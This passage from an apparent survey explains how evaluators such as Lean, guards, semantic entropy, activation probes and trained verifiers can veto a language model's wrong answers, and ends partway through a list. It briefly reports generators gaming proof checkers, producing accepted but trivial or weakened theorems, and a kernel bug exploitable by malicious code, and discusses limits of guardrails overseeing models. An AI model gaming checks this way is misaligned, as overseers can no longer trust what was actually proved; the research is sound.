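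### Proof checkers and the statements they check

Formal proofs avoid most of these problems, because a proof checker tracks exactly how each step depends on earlier ones. The best-known checker is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, regardless of how the generator found the proof or how many bad ones it wrote first. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search".

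The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 shows that an evaluator can check a proof without seeing the work that produced it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the flow could reach infinite speed at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged almost 5 million messages over 88 hours and proved that it can. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, which accepted it. Nobody had to read the messages or trust the agents, because Lean would have rejected the proof if any false step had ended up in it.

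The kernel can itself have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that let maliciously written code get a false theorem accepted as proved. The more common problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the proof.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) shows how this happens with the rule that, for any two numbers a and b that are zero or more, the square root of their product is at most their average, or √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. If a generator writes the formal version with the condition that both numbers are at least 1, the theorem is true and the proof goes through, but it no longer covers ½ and ⅓. A subtler mistake is to require only that a + b is zero or more. This allows 10 and −1, whose product has no real square root. Lean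 returns 0 in such cases, which is less than the average of 4.5, so the inequality holds for these numbers only because of Lean's convention.

*FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways a translation can change a claim's meaning, such as dropping an assumption, reversing an implication or substituting a different, provable claim. A generator that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is likely to find such errors. According to the mathematician John Baez, an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of one of Paul Erdős's open problems by exploiting an error in its formal statement.

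Mickus and Petkevičius also audited a collaborative project on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Its website marked five of ten goals as "Proved", but only three of the proofs established the full claim. The other two covered particular numerical cases. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open goal and produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none completed any part of the goal. The problem of trivial claims can therefore arise even when every claim is proved.

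The safest remedy is to have a person write the formal statement, have the generator supply only the proof, and have a program confirm that the generator hasn't changed the statement. If a model has to judge whether a formal statement matches an informal one, the system's design can still limit the effect of its mistakes. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which uses ordinary programs to find candidate theorems and audit their proofs, and a language model only to judge whether the meanings match. The model can mislabel what a theorem says, but it can't turn an unproved theorem into a proved one.

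Those errors are still frequent. Mickus and Petkevičius report that in the LeanTrail tests, 17.9% of the matches Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements but recognized only 52.4% of the correct ones. So even with a nearly perfect proof checker, a system that translates ordinary language into Lean also depends on a much less reliable evaluator that runs before the checker.

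### Why no evaluator can judge all of arithmetic

Lean accepts a true statement only if someone supplies a proof. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every statement about whole numbers, whether it is true.

Their theorem is about a generator that can produce every finite string of characters. A policy is the set of strings the system should block. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict, and it is exact if it blocks everything in the policy and nothing else. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine whether any given string is in the policy. By the theorem, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

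An exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide the policy. If the policy is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. They can run the generator on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces that string. This search always ends because the generator can produce every string. They then give the guard the string and the prompt that led to it, and the guard's verdict is the answer.

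No algorithm can decide whether every sentence about whole numbers, addition and multiplication is true. Such an algorithm could list all the true sentences by testing each sentence in turn, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can produce that list. So every guard makes infinitely many mistakes on these sentences, and one that blocks every falsehood must also block infinitely many truths. Lean stays within this limit by checking something easier, whether a particular proof establishes a particular statement, and it rejects true statements that come without a proof.

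The theorem sets no minimum on how often an evaluator errs in use, because it counts strings without regard to how likely they are. Suppose a million answers make up 99.9% of everything a system writes. A guard could store a list of the true ones and block everything else. It would never accept a false answer, and it would block a true one less than 0.1% of the time. All of its infinitely many mistakes would be on answers the system almost never gives. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any policy and any error rate above zero. They don't show how to build it. Someone would have to find out which of the million answers are true, and no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

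A low average also offers little protection against a user who deliberately looks for falsehoods that the guard accepts, since that user's prompts are not typical. The theorem doesn't apply to a generator with a fixed maximum output length. The number of forbidden outputs is then finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, though it might have to be an enormous list.

Undecidability is hardly a concern for the question-answering system. A birthday has only 366 possible values, and a reliable record would settle which is right, but the evaluator has no such record.

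### Agreement among the generator's own answers

An evaluator that has neither a source nor a proof can still look for signs that the generator is guessing, as the two-answer check on SimpleQA did. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends that check to many answers and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

The system samples, say, ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The system blocks the answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold. Without grouping by meaning, the entropy could be high even when the model gives the same answer every time, because the wording may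 vary.

Obeso and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUC, here the probability that a wrong item looks more suspicious than a right one, was 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.71 on names, dates and other details in long answers. The extra sampling didn't clearly help, since the model's uncertainty about each next token, which takes much less computation to measure, reached 0.84 on trivia and 0.71 on long answers. Semantic entropy did better on mathematics problems, with 0.79 against 0.69.

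Like the two-answer check, semantic entropy misses consistent errors. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is 0. It also penalizes questions with many right answers. Ten attempts to name a Dickens novel may produce six different books, all correct.

### Signals inside the generator

A probe checks for signs of error without generating extra answers. While a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, for example). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token is part of something false. This takes almost no extra computing because the generator already calculates the activations.

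Obeso's group trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations, using about 25,000 answers. The labels for the long answers came from web searches. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Adding small trainable adjustments to the generator's weights raised this to 0.90, but it means the evaluator alters the generator. This version caught 72% of the made-up details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

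Some of these probes transferred well to new material. The stronger version kept its AUC of about 0.9 on medical questions that were not in its training data, and it reached 0.88 on mathematics problems, which contain no names or dates to invent. Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that a probe doesn't depend entirely on internal signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, so a developer could attach one to a separate model that reads the generator's output. Probes trained on short trivia answers transferred less well, staying about 0.10 behind on long answers however many training examples they had.

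Other experiments give reasons for caution. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes in some early layers judged almost all such statements correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They had apparently learned something about wording instead of truth. Probes in the middle layers handled negation but became unreliable when judging a statement required the model to calculate or count, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

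How well a probe works also depends on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, but that a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on all five. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This helps if developers know in advance which kinds of error to expect.

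Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to reduce one cause of poor transfer, which is that probes can learn features that only correlate with correctness. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, a probe can learn to detect length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with the correct word and the incorrect one, so its length alone could not help the probe. Trained on one set of trivia questions, these probes had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asked about obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes on the new questions in five of six comparisons.

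The models in that experiment had only two or three billion parameters, and Obeso's results suggest that probes work better on larger models. Still, 0.57 is barely above guessing, and generators most need a veto on obscure subjects. A developer would have to test a probe on the kind of question the system will face, using labels from a more reliable source than the probe.

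## Finding out whether judging is easier than writing

A veto over a language model depends on three assumptions. Recognizing a right answer must take less knowledge or effort than producing one. The evaluator must have this advantage on the errors the generator makes. And the advantage must be large enough to outweigh the loss of correct answers the evaluator will block by mistake. An evaluator that can search the web or read a database may get its advantage from that evidence. If it works from memory, whether the veto is useful depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

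### When checking takes less work than finding

Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a full grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking is easier than solving in reasoning generally, because a model solving a problem has to discover a chain of deductions that holds together from beginning to end, while a model checking a solution only has to test whether the given chain is valid.

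*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone can turn an evaluator into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between finding and checking is the work of searching. For a long proof, that work is enormous. For a birthday, there are only 365 candidates, ignoring leap days, and a program could try them all. An evaluator that accepted only the right date would therefore already contain the information needed to produce it.

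The effort of searching for an answer can't explain much of a gap between judging and writing on short factual questions, and experiments find a smaller gap there. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 language models solve problems and judge solutions. Judging helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions about science, social science or common sense, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

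*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore separates three kinds of gap. The computational gap is that a solution can be easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. The aesthetic gap is being able to recognize great prose but not write it, which nobody can measure objectively. The factual gap is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it, as when you can't recall a name but recognize it on a list. A truth veto for short questions requires the factual gap.

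### Recognizing what a model cannot recall

There is good evidence that models store facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason first reduces this to 11–12%.

A veto can't always make use of such knowledge, because an evaluator can only release what the generator writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times, and trained a probe on each model's activations to score the answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

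Davidson's group wanted to see how the factual gap arises, so they invented 150 facts that no model had been trained on. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They took a small and a larger model from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and trained them on ten differently worded sentences per fact, with no questions included. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one.

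Every model learned to judge the facts before it could produce them. Partway through training, a model could judge well above chance while giving almost no right answers. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. Developers would not notice the gap from the loss, their usual measure of training progress, because the loss can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes.

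When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows how often a particular fact appeared in their models' training data, so for commercial models Davidson and colleagues used public coverage as a stand-in. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which the press covers heavily, NBA basketball scores, which get less attention, and winning lottery numbers, which people soon forget. The events dated from 2002 to 2024. The researchers made wrong candidates by altering the true figures, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

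The results fell into three stages. With too little coverage, the models could neither produce nor judge the facts. With more, they could often judge a figure that they could not produce, and with plenty they did both well. Stock values reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. Averaged over the three subjects, with the models set to reason only briefly, the figures were:

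| Model | Right answers produced | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

More reasoning didn't reliably produce a better evaluator. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right candidates, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. The models also never declined to judge, even when they had no basis for a verdict. GPT 5.4 Nano declined to answer most questions on the less covered subjects but gave a verdict on every candidate. One model accepted a set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts usually match the records.

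A veto that relies on the model's memory therefore helps most when the model has seen some data on a subject, but too little to generate correct answers reliably. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Of 100 scores it wrote, a veto at those rates would release 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones, cutting the share of errors from 50% to 13%. For lottery numbers, the evaluator has too little data to help, and for recent stock values there are few errors left to block. These limits depend on the evaluator's data, so a separately trained evaluator, or one with a reliable source, could help with facts that were rare in the generator's training data.

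### After a fact changes

A veto that relies on memory is weaker when the right answer has changed. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences for their invented facts so that each fact had a new answer, then trained the models further. The models stopped producing the old answers, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old and the new, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They found traces of it when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on the weekly Billboard music chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in an adjacent week than at rejecting another song chosen at random from the top ten.

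This is a problem for a veto, because out-of-date answers are a very common kind of wrong answer. It probably happens because the new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. News reports can likewise announce a new chief executive without adding that the previous one no longer holds the job.

This fits the theorem by Karbasi and colleagues that a detector generally needs labeled examples of error. They prove that learning to detect errors from true statements alone is exactly as hard as working out which of the possible sets of truths is the real one, a problem studied since the 1960s.

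A small example shows why it can be impossible to detect errors from true examples alone, even when writing true statements is easy. Suppose that all even numbers count as true, and that either all odd numbers do too or only those up to some unknown limit. A generator can write true numbers forever by sticking to even ones. Suppose another generator writes every whole number, and a detector has to decide whether any of them are false. The true examples so far include the odd numbers up to 99. Perhaps 99 is the limit, or perhaps 101 hasn't come up yet. If the detector decides that there is a limit, a larger odd number may appear. If it decides that there is none, new odd numbers may stop appearing for a long time. Some sequences of examples would keep it switching between the two answers forever.

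In this setting, writing is easier than judging, but a veto needs judging to be easier. Karbasi's group contrast their result with an earlier proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a generator can learn to write new true statements for every countable collection. But that generator is free to choose what to write about, as the one with the even numbers does, while a system asked for someone's birthday has to answer that question.

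With labeled errors, the detector only needs to report a problem as soon as it sees a statement labeled false that the generator can write. This works because the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label. The rule only checks labeled statements, so it cannot judge new ones, and how many labels a practical evaluator needs remains an open question.

### The errors the generator actually makes

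Davidson's group tested the commercial models on altered figures, but a veto has to catch the generator's own mistakes. These are harder to catch because a generator tends to write wrong answers that its training made probable, and an evaluator with similar training is likely to rate the same answers as plausible.

This may explain a conflict in the research. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier study by Yuda Song's group, found no gap on ordinary factual questions when a model judged its own answers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model had seen those facts often enough to close the gap. Another possibility is that the model's own errors were harder to reject than altered figures would have been.

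The most direct evidence on real errors comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged the answers of all 15. Errors from better generators were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradicted themselves and made other visible slips, whereas strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

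False rejections had a different cause. The evaluators often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. This happened in 39% of the false rejections on hard mathematics problems.

As a result, evaluators helped weak and middling generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. For strong generators, neither GPT-4o nor a much smaller evaluator raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. All of these models are old now, but using a newer evaluator may not change much if the generator improves too.

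Lu and colleagues found that the strongest reasoning models in their study gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. When a model already checks its work as it writes, a second check by the same model finds little more.

### What the Is-It-Valid proof compares

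Kalai and colleagues proved that a generator errs at least about twice as often as an evaluator made from the generator's own probabilities. This does not settle whether judging is easier than writing, because the two error rates are measured on different sets of statements.

The evaluator's rate comes from the even mix of valid statements and random errors, a test that Kalai's group call Is-It-Valid. Its threshold for accepting a statement is a probability of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the generator's error rate, err_iiv the evaluator's error rate on the test, and |V| the number of valid statements. Then:

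err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the generator writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would make the model fit its data better.

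Suppose a generator knows 60% of people's birthdays and picks a random date for everyone else. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The evaluator accepts the birthdays that the generator knows. For everyone else, each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the evaluator rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges 40% of the valid half of the test and none of the random errors in the other half, so it is wrong on 20% of the test. δ is zero because the known birthdays account for 60% of both the generator's answers and the data. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate for the generator of 2 × 20% − 1/364, or 39.7%, and the true rate is 39.9%.

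The proof tracks how the generator divides its probability between valid statements and errors. If the evaluator rejects valid statements, the generator has given them little probability, and unless the generator is badly calibrated, most of the missing probability must have gone to errors. If the evaluator accepts an error, the generator gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is the chance of picking it when the test draws an error at random. The factor of two appears because each half of the test counts for only half of the evaluator's error rate.

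A generator could avoid the bound, and never be wrong, by replying "I don't know" about the 40% of people whose birthdays it doesn't know. If the training data always gave a date, δ would then be 40% and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. The theorem therefore explains why pretraining produces errors, but it doesn't show that a finished system must make them.

The theorem doesn't cover evaluators with other evidence, such as a register of births, and it doesn't show that an evaluator will catch the generator's errors. Suppose the generator always gives the same wrong date for one person, and the evaluator accepts it. That date is only one of 364 possible errors about the person, so accepting it barely affects the evaluator's score on the random half of the test. In use, however, the evaluator sees only that date for the person, so it accepts the error every time.

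### How large the advantage must be

Davidson and colleagues score a generator by g, the share of questions it answers correctly. They score an evaluator by the share of candidates it judges correctly. If α is the share of candidates that are wrong, t the share of right candidates accepted and f the share of wrong ones accepted, this is:

(1 − α) × t + α × (1 − f)

They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is what an evaluator would score by always giving the same verdict. If only 10% of candidates are wrong, accepting everything scores 90%, so an evaluator gets credit only for scoring above 90%.

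When a model judges its own answers, α is its own error rate, and the gap is the judging score minus g. In the earlier table of 100 answers, 70 were right. The evaluator accepted 63 of those and blocked 24 of the 30 wrong ones, so it judged 87 answers correctly and the gap is 87 − 70 = 17 points. The gap always equals the wrong answers blocked minus the right answers blocked, here 24 − 7. It therefore gives equal weight to blocking a right answer and accepting a wrong one, though many users would not consider them equally bad.

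A veto can therefore be useful even when judging is harder than writing. Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time and its evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Per 100 answers, the evaluator blocks 3 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones, so the gap is negative. But errors fall from 5% of the answers written to 2.3% of those released. A veto can also be useless when the gap is large. If the generator is always wrong and the evaluator blocks everything, the gap is 100 points, but the system never gives an answer.

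The evaluator only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones (t > f) for the released answers to be more accurate than the written ones. Lu and colleagues measure the improvement as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus g. For the 100 answers, that is 91% − 70%, or 21 percentage points.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the kind of errors the evaluator has to catch. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as well as it judged the altered figures on average, its accuracy would rise from 45% to about 65%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's would rise from 65% to about 90%, though these estimates are optimistic. An evaluator that accepted 90% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, the false acceptance rate for Qwen3-32B's errors, would raise a generator's accuracy only from 70% to about 72%.

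### Why not use the evaluator alone?

If a veto needs a very good evaluator, it might be better to use the evaluator alone. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the Scientist AI guardrail in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much weaker than the model can reliably recognize the prompts that lead to harmful output. Bengio's group accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball's group ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted system when the trusted one has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run.

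The objection is mostly right for birthdays, because a system that can give accurate probabilities for all 365 dates can pick the most likely one itself. But the objection is much weaker when search takes a lot of computation. Lean can check a proof quickly, but finding one by testing every possible string would take far too long, so something else has to propose candidates.

A generator's proposals also carry information that a yes-or-no evaluator may lack. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right dates and 1% of wrong ones. If it tested every date in the year, it would probably accept the right one, but it would also accept three or four wrong ones and couldn't choose between them. If it judged only the answers of a generator that is right half the time, about 99% of the answers it accepted would be right, assuming it caught the generator's errors as easily as other wrong dates.

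Another possible reply is that people may trust a system to judge but not to write freely or act. A system that only outputs a probability has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that composes long answers. This matters more for Scientist AI, which Bengio's group designed to prevent harm, than for a system that answers questions about birthdays.

### A test for a builder

A builder can check whether these assumptions hold for a particular system with a few hundred questions and one round of judging:

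1. Collect questions of the kind that users will ask, with answers from a reliable source. Include obscure subjects and facts that have changed recently.
2. Have the generator answer each question once, and mark the answers right or wrong.
3. Give the evaluator those answers without the marks, along with whatever evidence it will have in use. Work out t and f.
4. Compare the share of accepted answers that are right with the generator's accuracy.
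5. Have the evaluator answer the same questions itself, using the same evidence.

Suppose the generator gets 120 of 200 questions right, and the evaluator accepts 102 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Then t is 85% and f is 30%. Accuracy rises from 60% for all answers to 81% for the accepted ones, but the evaluator rejects 18 right answers. With only 80 wrong answers, the true f could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 41%, so a small difference between t and f would be weak evidence that the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones.

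Planting errors in correct answers saves time, but the evaluator may catch those far more easily than the generator's own errors. The builder should also total the results for obscure and well-known subjects separately, since an evaluator can have a good average while guessing about the obscure ones. If the evaluator by itself answers more questions correctly than the combined system and makes no more errors, the builder can drop the generator. For facts that have changed, the builder should also show the evaluator the old answer. If it accepts both the old and the new, it needs an up-to-date source to check against.

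## Filtering and reranking finished answers

An evaluator is simplest to use after the generator has finished an answer. The system can filter answers, releasing one if the evaluator accepts it and asking for another if not. It can also rerank them, generating several and releasing the one the evaluator scores highest. Researchers often make the evaluator by training a language model on answers known to be right or wrong.

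### Training on labeled answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard recipe in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They first trained a generator on the problems, stopping early because more training made its answers less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled a solution right if its final answer matched the known one. A second model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. Given a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system released the one that the second model rated most likely to be right.

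With six billion parameters in each model, this system did slightly better than a generator with 175 billion parameters answering alone. But reranking didn't help when there were too few training problems, probably because the evaluator memorized the right answers instead of learning to recognize good reasoning.

Labeling by final answer is easy, but it counts a solution as right even if faulty reasoning happened to produce the right number. Cobbe and colleagues also suspect that the evaluator often relied on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning closely, because a large generator with a small evaluator did much better than a small generator with a large one.

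Accuracy rose as the system drew up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. A larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the evaluator scores too highly, and reranking picks the solution with the highest score. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions improved the results. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions when the system drew 100, and with about the top 30 when it drew 3,200.

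### Judging each step

When an evaluator is trained on final answers, its training data doesn't show where each wrong solution went wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4 as right, wrong or unclear, up to the first wrong step. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Obvious errors add little to an evaluator's training, so the researchers favored solutions that their current evaluator rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way reduced the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

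The resulting evaluator estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 82%, and if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to about 8%. Longer solutions also score lower, with thirty steps at 98% giving 55%. A veto with one fixed cutoff would therefore block long correct solutions more often than short ones.

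On 500 competition problems, reranking with this step-level evaluator solved 78.2%. An evaluator trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote, which releases the most common final answer. The step-level evaluator's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. Because the two evaluators had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, with labels from the large step-level evaluator, and training on step labels still gave better results. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level evaluator got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

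Human labels for each step of a solution are expensive and may no longer be necessary. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an evaluator to reason about a solution before judging its final answer, and rewards it only for judging that answer correctly. The paper reports that this training can also improve the evaluator's judgment of individual steps.

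### Reasoning before the verdict

The evaluators above read a solution and output numbers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead trained an evaluator to write a check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks.

In one test problem, Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 a month each, but Tim gets 20% off for taking both. A wrong solution priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. An evaluator that only outputs a score gave this solution 0.999, while the one that wrote out its checks gave it 0.0015.

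Such an evaluator learns from written checks, which the researchers had another model write. Filtering these checks by verdict alone would have let in careless ones, because a careless check gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. The researchers therefore showed the model a correct solution while it wrote, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. They then trained the evaluator on these checks without showing it the correct solution. On GSM8K, reranking with this evaluator raised the score of Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, from 73% to 93.4%.

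An evaluator may write out its check of an answer and still not use what it wrote. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a problem in which Sara earns nothing for the first four times she mows a lawn. The evaluator copied that condition word for word, then approved a solution in which she was paid for every mowing.

A good reranker may also need adjusting before it can serve as a veto. In a problem about the equation of a line, Zhang and colleagues' evaluator found an arithmetic error, but the solution's average score was still 0.438. Reranking would pass over this solution if a correct one scored higher, but a veto with a cutoff of 0.4 would release it.

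### Scores and reasoning at equal cost

Generating a written check of every candidate can take more computing than generating the candidates. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether that computing is better used to generate more candidates. Their generator had 32 billion parameters, and they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator that outputs only a score. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the computing needed to generate them. Heimdall, an evaluator that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, used about one and a half times as much computing as generating the solutions, even with only one check of each.

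The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on three sets of hard mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every row except the first uses 32 candidates, with either the small evaluator or no evaluator.

| What the system releases | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
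| The most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| The candidate with the highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| The answer with the highest total score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

Releasing the highest-scoring candidate did worse than a simple vote on all three mathematics sets. The best method in the table adds up the scores of all the candidates that reach the same answer, so a right answer that ten candidates reach can outweigh a single wrong solution with a very high score.

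On AIME 2025, combining scores with votes beat Heimdall until the total compute was about enough to write 35 solutions. Above that, Heimdall did better because extra solutions no longer helped much. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) also favors solutions over checks, and recommends increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

These comparisons are only partly relevant to a veto. Voting rewards agreement, so it can't catch an error that the generator makes every time, and every method in the table always releases an answer. A veto also needs a score that means the same thing from one question to the next. The evaluator in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), is a promising way to get one. It assesses all the candidates for a question together and outputs a probability for each. On hard mathematics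 problems, the probability it gave the chosen answer was close to how often such answers were right. It scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that compared them in writing took about 130 seconds. The generator in these tests had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers can also get finer scores from an ordinary language model without training it. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate candidates from 1 to 20. They averaged all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking the most probable rating. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, ordinary ratings tied in 27% of comparisons. With the averages, the model put the successful attempt ahead of the failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%.

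To choose among many attempts, Kwok's group ran a tournament that compared each attempt with a few early leaders. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 for every pair. The system completed 86.5% of the tasks in the second version of Terminal-Bench, a record at the time.

How much an evaluator can add depends on the candidates. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* found that when three larger models each answered GSM8K problems four times, the majority was right 96.9% of the time and at least one answer was right 99.0% of the time. Even a perfect evaluator could have added only 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator can add more when right answers are often in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on Countdown, a number puzzle, an evaluator chose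 wrongly 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting, counting only puzzles where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers.

Even when reranking improves on the vote, the evaluator might do better by answering the questions itself. In one test on videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that the evaluator was about one point more accurate this way than when it chose among another model's answers.

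### Rejecting and trying again

Reranking has to release something, but a system that filters can stay silent. The basic procedure, reject-and-resample, has four steps:

1. Draw a candidate from the generator.
2. If the evaluator accepts it, release it and stop.
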